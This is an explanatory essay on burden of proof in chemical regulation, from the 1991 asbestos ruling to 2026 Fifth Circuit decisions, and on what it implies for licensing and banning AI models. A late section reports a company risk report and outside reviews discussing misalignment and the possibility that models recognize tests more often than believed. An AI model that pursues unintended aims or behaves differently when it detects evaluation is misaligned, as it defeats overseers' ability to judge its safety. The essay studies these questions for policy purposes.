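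The companies won in 1991 because EPA had not met its burden of proof, but they lost in 2026 because they had not met their own burden of showing standing. The industry associations gave standing only a sentence and a citation in their opening brief, and did not identify any member company that the ban would harm. Olin, a chemical company that EPA regulated directly, had withdrawn from the case in May. The union described thousands of workers exposed to gaskets but, as Gelman notes, did not name any of them.

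The ban therefore stands, but no court has decided whether EPA justified it. The dispute over section 9 is also unresolved. In the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *U.S. Chamber Coalition Amicus Brief Texas Chemistry Council v. EPA* (2024), business groups argued that TSCA has only a "limited gap-filling function", much as the budget office had forty years earlier.

### The methylene chloride rule

The same court did rule on the merits of another ban, on methylene chloride, a solvent used in paint strippers that has killed dozens of workers over the past several decades. In 2020 EPA examined 53 uses one by one and found that 47 posed an unreasonable risk to health, according to Bergeson (2026), in *Appellate Court Grants Industry Petitioners’ Petition for Review*. The Biden administration replaced these findings with a single finding for the "whole chemical". In 2024 it banned 40 of the uses and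 allowed the other 13 under strict controls.

On September 15, 2026, in *East Fork Enterprises v. EPA*, the Fifth Circuit vacated both the rule and the risk finding. It held that EPA had made "errors of law" and that substantial evidence did not support its decision. The court also rejected a challenge by the Sierra Club, an environmental group. Jones (2026), in *Methylene Chloride Ruling Limits EPA Rule*, a news article, describes three main objections:

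- **Whole-chemical finding.** The court held that EPA must judge the risk of each use separately.
- **Protective equipment.** EPA had assumed that workers wore none. The court found that this lacked substantial evidence and conflicted with past practice and workplace safety standards.
- **Exposure limits.** EPA had set an eight-hour limit of 2 parts per million, while the existing workplace limit was 25. The court questioned whether EPA had shown that the lower limit was necessary.

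In *The East Fork Decision*, Bergeson (2026) adds that the court called EPA's risk analysis arbitrary and inconsistent with the law's requirement to use the best available science. The court also held that EPA may not dismiss evidence in its own record without a robust justification.

These objections had little to do with the parts of the law that Congress removed in 2016. EPA lost even though it no longer had to find the least burdensome measure or weigh costs when it judged the risk. This is good evidence for Rothschild's view that reformers had focused too narrowly on cost-benefit analysis. The arguments over separate uses and worker protection closely resemble those of the 1980s, when the budget office wanted EPA to analyze about 30 uses of asbestos one by one.

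EPA could also have avoided some of the damage. It had cleared only six uses in 2020, so it already had separate risk findings for at least 34 of the 40 uses it later banned. It might have used those findings to defend many of the bans, although the court also criticized its risk analysis and could have struck them down for that reason.

But the ruling also counts against Rothschild's proposed remedy. In 2023 she recommended that EPA assess risks without assuming that workers have any protective equipment, and consider equipment only later, when it chooses restrictions. The court rejected much the same approach in *East Fork*. EPA would apparently need evidence of how often workers in each use go without equipment or wear equipment that fails. That is a heavy demand for a chemical with 53 uses, and it comes from the substantial evidence test, which Congress kept. Congress also kept the words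 "to the extent necessary" from the 1976 law, and by Jones's account the court read them as a limit on how strict EPA could be. So the law was still part of the problem, though not because of the provisions that reformers had attacked.

*East Fork* is an imperfect test because EPA did not fully defend its rule. Bloomberg Law's *EPA Reverses Stance in Defense of Ban on Most Uses of Solvent* (2025) reported that the agency abandoned two of its legal positions three weeks before the hearing. The case was also the first about the new kind of rule that the 2016 amendments require, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judges Mull Impact of EPA’s Worker Safety Issue in Solvent Rule* (2025).

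Before *East Fork*, other courts had already faulted EPA for regulating too little, as well as for not proving its case. In May 2026 the Ninth Circuit, another federal appeals court, sent back a rule on the flame retardant decaBDE because EPA had not properly addressed exposure through waste, wastewater and sewage sludge. Beveridge & Diamond's *Ninth Circuit Directs EPA to Consider Whether DecaBDE Rule Should Extend* explains that the rule stayed in force while EPA reconsidered it. Rothschild had warned about this kind of omission, and here a court was willing to correct it.

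The burden of proof can also stop EPA from getting the data it needs. In July 2024 a federal appeals court in Washington applied the substantial evidence test to EPA orders requiring companies to test their chemicals, and ruled against the agency (Borst, 2024, *DC Circuit tosses EPA chemical test orders*). So when EPA lacks data on a chemical, it must gather substantial evidence before it can make the manufacturer produce more data.

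## What the case can teach about regulating AI

Writers on AI have borrowed from chemicals law and from the history of asbestos, but they seem to have overlooked *Corrosion Proof Fittings* itself. The best-known comparison comes from Jonathan Zittrain, a Harvard law professor. The Berkman Klein Center's *Are We Already Living in a Tech Dystopia?* (2020) quotes him likening machine learning to asbestos because companies build it into other products, people use it without knowing, and it is very hard to remove later. HealthExec's *Some experts are seriously wary of AI in healthcare* quotes a similar remark of his about "latent bad effects". Both remarks are about asbestos as a material, not the ban or the ruling.

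An essay, *What if AI systems are the forever chemicals of our time?*, comes closer, since it discusses TSCA and the disputes over asbestos. It describes how US agencies produced very different risk estimates from the same studies because they started from different assumptions, so whoever chose the assumptions largely decided the result. The essay recommends estimating a risk separately from deciding whether to accept it. Rothschild makes a related point about which asbestos deaths EPA chose to count. Congress tried this kind of separation in 2016, and *East Fork* suggests that the dispute continued, but over the risk estimate.

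Other writers treat chemicals law as a model. A blog post, *Can the regulation of hazardous substances help us think about regulation* (2020), applies the European Union's principle of "no data no market" to uses such as facial recognition. Companies would have to register their systems, test them by agreed methods and document their safety. *AI-relevant regulatory precedents* (Anderson-Samways, Delaney and colleagues, 2024) ranks US agencies as possible case studies for AI regulation, and EPA scores almost twice as high as the next agency. The ranking uses measures such as the number of restrictions an agency imposes and the share of its staff with doctorates, but not how often its rules survive in court, where the asbestos ban failed.

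### The argument for making developers show safety

One argument for putting the burden of proof on AI developers is that they know far more about their systems than anyone else does. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) takes this argument from Judge Weeramantry's dissent in New Zealand's case over French nuclear tests. He reasoned that where damage may be irreversible, the party causing the risk should bear the burden of proof because it may hold most of the information. (The paper also cites an asbestos case, but that is a World Trade Organization ruling, not the Fifth Circuit's.) *Certified Safe* (2024) adds that AI developers are not particularly forthcoming about safety.

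TSCA's history supports this argument. Makers of existing chemicals did not have to test them, so they had little to gain by looking for danger and perhaps a lot to lose by finding it. According to the forever chemicals essay, DuPont toxicologists had linked low doses of PFAS, a family of synthetic chemicals, to enlarged livers in rats by about 1961, and the company suppressed the evidence.

It is also easier to keep a model off the market than to ban it once people use it. Blocking a model before release hurts its developer. A later ban also hurts the people who rely on the model, the businesses that have built products on it and the investors who have paid for it, and all of them can lobby or sue. If the developer has published the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, nobody can recall the copies. The AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, observes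 that enforcement often comes too late to repair the harm, and that review before sale puts the burden on the manufacturer. The nearest example from the asbestos case is brakes, where the court was more willing to accept a ban for new vehicles than for cars already on the road.

*Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) describes how such a system might work. Developers would need approval to train a model, to release its weights and to let other companies' software connect to it. Before development began, they would have to make a safety case, a structured argument that the model is safe enough to release.

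The difficulty is deciding what would count as proof. In *An FDA for AI?*, Carpenter and Ezell define approval regulation as licensing that depends on experiments, and warn that a simple version would be poorly suited to the most advanced AI. A drug trial measures what happens to patients, but no similar trial can show that a model will never help cause a catastrophe.

### The argument for making the state prove harm

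Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, argues that legislators cannot gather the information needed to regulate a fast-moving technology well. They end up writing guesses into law with the help of the largest companies, and slow procedures make the mistakes hard to correct. Dickinson prefers general law, such as fraud, contract and liability for injuries, which judges can adapt as disputes arise. ICLE, a law and economics research center, adds that waiting has an "option value". A government that waits can still regulate later with better information, but one that has imposed a bad rule cannot give companies back what they spent complying with it.

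California's Senate Bill 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, shows how quickly a rule can become outdated. It covered models that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations and over $100 million to train. *Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags* (2026) cites a projection that the cost of training a model of that size would fall from about $155 million in 2024 to $31 million by 2029. The law would then no longer have covered such models, and officials would have had no power to lower the dollar threshold. Political pressure contributed to this weakness, along with bad forecasting. An earlier draft had also covered any model likely to perform as well as the ones above the computing threshold, but legislators removed that clause in response to the pressure.

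Asbestos offers some support for relying on the courts, since lawsuits probably helped drive it out of use while EPA's ban failed. But the lawsuits came after companies had exposed workers for decades, and the injuries were unusually easy to trace, because mesothelioma is rare and asbestosis has only one cause. Kaminski, in *Regulating the Risks of AI*, points out that AI harms often have complex causes or consist of many small injuries, which makes it hard to win compensation in court. And in a catastrophe, the damage could far exceed what the developer could pay.

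The asbestos case also complicates the worry that regulation entrenches incumbents, because TSCA favored established products by exempting them from the review that new chemicals had to pass. An AI law that required tests for new models but not existing ones would likewise favor the existing ones.

*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) offers a way to narrow the disagreement by distinguishing rules about what developers may do with AI from rules about how they go about it. Thin evidence can be a reason to postpone the first kind, but it is a reason to adopt the second, because those rules help regulators understand the risks. This answers the option value argument well, because waiting has value only if better information arrives. The 1976 law did not require anyone to produce that information for most existing chemicals. Herbosch's *Beyond the False Dichotomy* likewise favors a few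 inexpensive procedural duties, such as documentation.

### A hypothetical ban on an AI model

Suppose the 1976 version of section 6(a) applied to AI, and a regulator wanted to ban a model with 100 million users. The regulator has evidence that people use the model in ways that cause deaths.

| Measure | Cost | Deaths prevented | Cost per death prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warnings to users | $20 million | 5 | $4 million |
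| Restricting risky functions to approved users | $300 million | 30 | $10 million |
| Monitoring, and cutting off dangerous users | $600 million | 40 | $15 million |
| Ban | $10 billion | 50 | $200 million |

The regulator would have to fill in the first three rows of the table as well as the last. *What the New TSCA Has Accomplished* lists labeling and partial bans among the lighter measures that EPA had not adequately considered. Their closest equivalents here are warnings and restricted access. The ban prevents ten more deaths than monitoring and costs $9.4 billion more, or $940 million per additional death prevented. The regulator could argue that monitoring would fail in practice, but the 1991 court expected agencies to assume reasonable enforcement.

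The developer would next point out that users of the banned model could switch to a foreign model, or to an open-weight one that anyone can download and run without monitoring. If 30 of the 50 deaths happened anyway because users switched, the ban would prevent only 20, at a cost of $500 million each. It would then save fewer lives than restricting access, unless the restrictions also drove dangerous users elsewhere. The regulator would have to answer credible evidence that the likely replacements were dangerous, but it would not have to test every rival model.

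The ban looks hopeless without counting the regulator's main reason for it, a possible catastrophe that would kill a million people. If the ban lowered the chance of this by 1 in 1,000, it would prevent 1,000 deaths on average, at $10 million each. That is only slightly more than the asbestos bans on paper products and gaskets would have cost per life. If it lowered the chance by 1 in 100,000, it would prevent ten deaths on average, at $1 billion each. The case for the ban therefore depends on this probability, which nobody knows how to measure.

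If the regulator left the catastrophe out of its figures, preventing it would count as an unquantified benefit. The court allowed such benefits to decide close cases, but a rule that costs $200 million per death avoided is not a close case. If the regulator did estimate the benefit, it would have to support its number with substantial evidence and let the developer challenge it. The only evidence might be expert forecasts, which could easily differ by a factor of 100.

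The regulator would do better with a narrower or earlier ban. The court let EPA ban future uses of asbestos without estimating their costs and benefits. By the same reasoning, a regulator might find it easier to block a new use of a dangerous model than to end one that people already depended on. The regulator would still need to show that the model was dangerous, whereas nobody seriously disputed that asbestos was.

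### What an inconclusive review would decide

The *Risk Report* that the AI company Anthropic published on its own models in August 2026 shows how much depends on the burden of proof. One part deals with misalignment, meaning that a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. It argues that "unknown severe pervasive misalignment" is very unlikely and that the expected harm from known misalignment is low. It also lists limitations, such as the possibility that models recognize tests more often than the company believes.

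METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, reviewed this part of the report in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) thought the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, not because Anthropic's safeguards or training were good. They judged the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

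On this evidence, the state would lose if it had to prove an unreasonable risk, because the outside reviewers' best guess was that the risk was low. Anthropic would also lose if it had to rule out misalignment with confidence, but it would probably win if it only had to show that the risk was more likely than not to be low. The level of proof matters as much as who bears the burden. TSCA's original test for new chemicals falls in between, since missing data and a possible danger were enough for EPA to propose an order. A regulator could probably have met that test with METR's review, at least well enough to propose an order.

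In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but thought the models might plausibly have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. A companion study, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative for its conclusions, on the grounds that it could speed up other developers. Much of the redacted evidence also had several plausible interpretations.

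Secrecy of this kind hurts whichever side has to prove its case. A regulator trying to justify a ban would need evidence that it could present in court and that opponents could examine, as EPA learned in 1991. If the developer bore the burden instead, it would have to decide whether to reveal its secrets or risk losing approval.

### Existing duties and Amodei's proposals

Existing laws make developers produce some evidence. The EU's AI Act of 2024 requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The reporting duty is not entirely clear because, as the Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* explains, the Act defines a serious incident only for "AI systems", which it treats as distinct from models. California's Senate Bill 53, passed in 2025, requires large developers to publish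 their safety frameworks, report on new models when they release them and tell the state about critical safety incidents.

Neither law makes these developers get a license before releasing a general-purpose model. They have to supply information, but the issue isn't automatically decided against them if that information fails to show that the model is safe. Even this duty to supply information is more than the 1976 law required of the makers of existing chemicals.

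Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, goes further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), proposing that the leading AI companies be required to assess their models' risks, submit to outside testing and accept evaluators inside their offices. The government could block risky training, and companies would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He opposes a general pause.

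The waiting period resembles the 90 days' notice that TSCA required for new chemicals. That precedent suggests a delay does little good unless the regulator receives useful test results during it, which TSCA did not ensure. Outside testing and resident evaluators would help provide such results. The power to block training raises the same question as section 6(a) about what the government must show before using it.

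Axios's *AI leaders beg* (December 2026) reported that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry shapes regulation for its own benefit. Dickinson's argument about incumbents explains why the charge is plausible, since Anthropic could afford testing that a smaller rival might not. But the waiting period would mainly slow companies that already have very strong models, including Anthropic. Voluntary restraint also looks unreliable. ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its systems twice as fast as a year earlier, despite Amodei's calls to slow down.

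A better reason for suspicion is what companies might get in return. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) thought an earlier, leaked draft bill from Anthropic was not clearly better than passing nothing, given how many state laws it would have overridden. The chemical industry obtained a similar concession in 2016.

### Where the comparison breaks down

EPA could draw on decades of studies of asbestos workers, but the gravest harms people fear from AI are forecasts. The court reasonably asked for figures that EPA could have calculated, but this does not show that a regulator should have to produce figures that nobody can calculate. The case also gives little support for acting on forecasts, since asbestos had already killed a great many people before EPA proposed a ban. The comparison works better for harms AI may already be causing gradually. The forever chemicals essay gives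 the example of a hiring system that consistently ranks some candidates lower.

AI also changes much faster. Asbestos was the same mineral in 1989 as in 1979, but according to the essay, small adjustments can meaningfully change how safe a model is. A ten-year rulemaking about one model would end long after its developer had replaced it, so an AI rule would have to cover a class of models or abilities. A court might then object, as the Fifth Circuit did in *East Fork*, that the regulator had not judged each use separately. Asbestos use was also falling while EPA worked on its ban, whereas AI use is growing, so delay has different effects.

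The 1991 ruling also interpreted only one statute. An AI law need not include that statute's "least burdensome" requirement, and courts might review it under a more lenient test than substantial evidence. Legislators could also require a license before release, which would keep a model off the market until its developer had justified releasing it. But many AI systems produce text and images, so restricting them raises constitutional questions about free speech that a ban on asbestos pipe did not.

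But shifting the burden would not remove the need for evidence. A regulator that refused a license would have to explain to a court why the developer's tests were inadequate. If no test could satisfy the regulator, the developer could fairly call the licensing system a ban. A regulator that approved a model on weak evidence might also face a challenge, as EPA did over the flame retardant decaBDE. So a licensing law would have to specify which tests count and what results are good enough.
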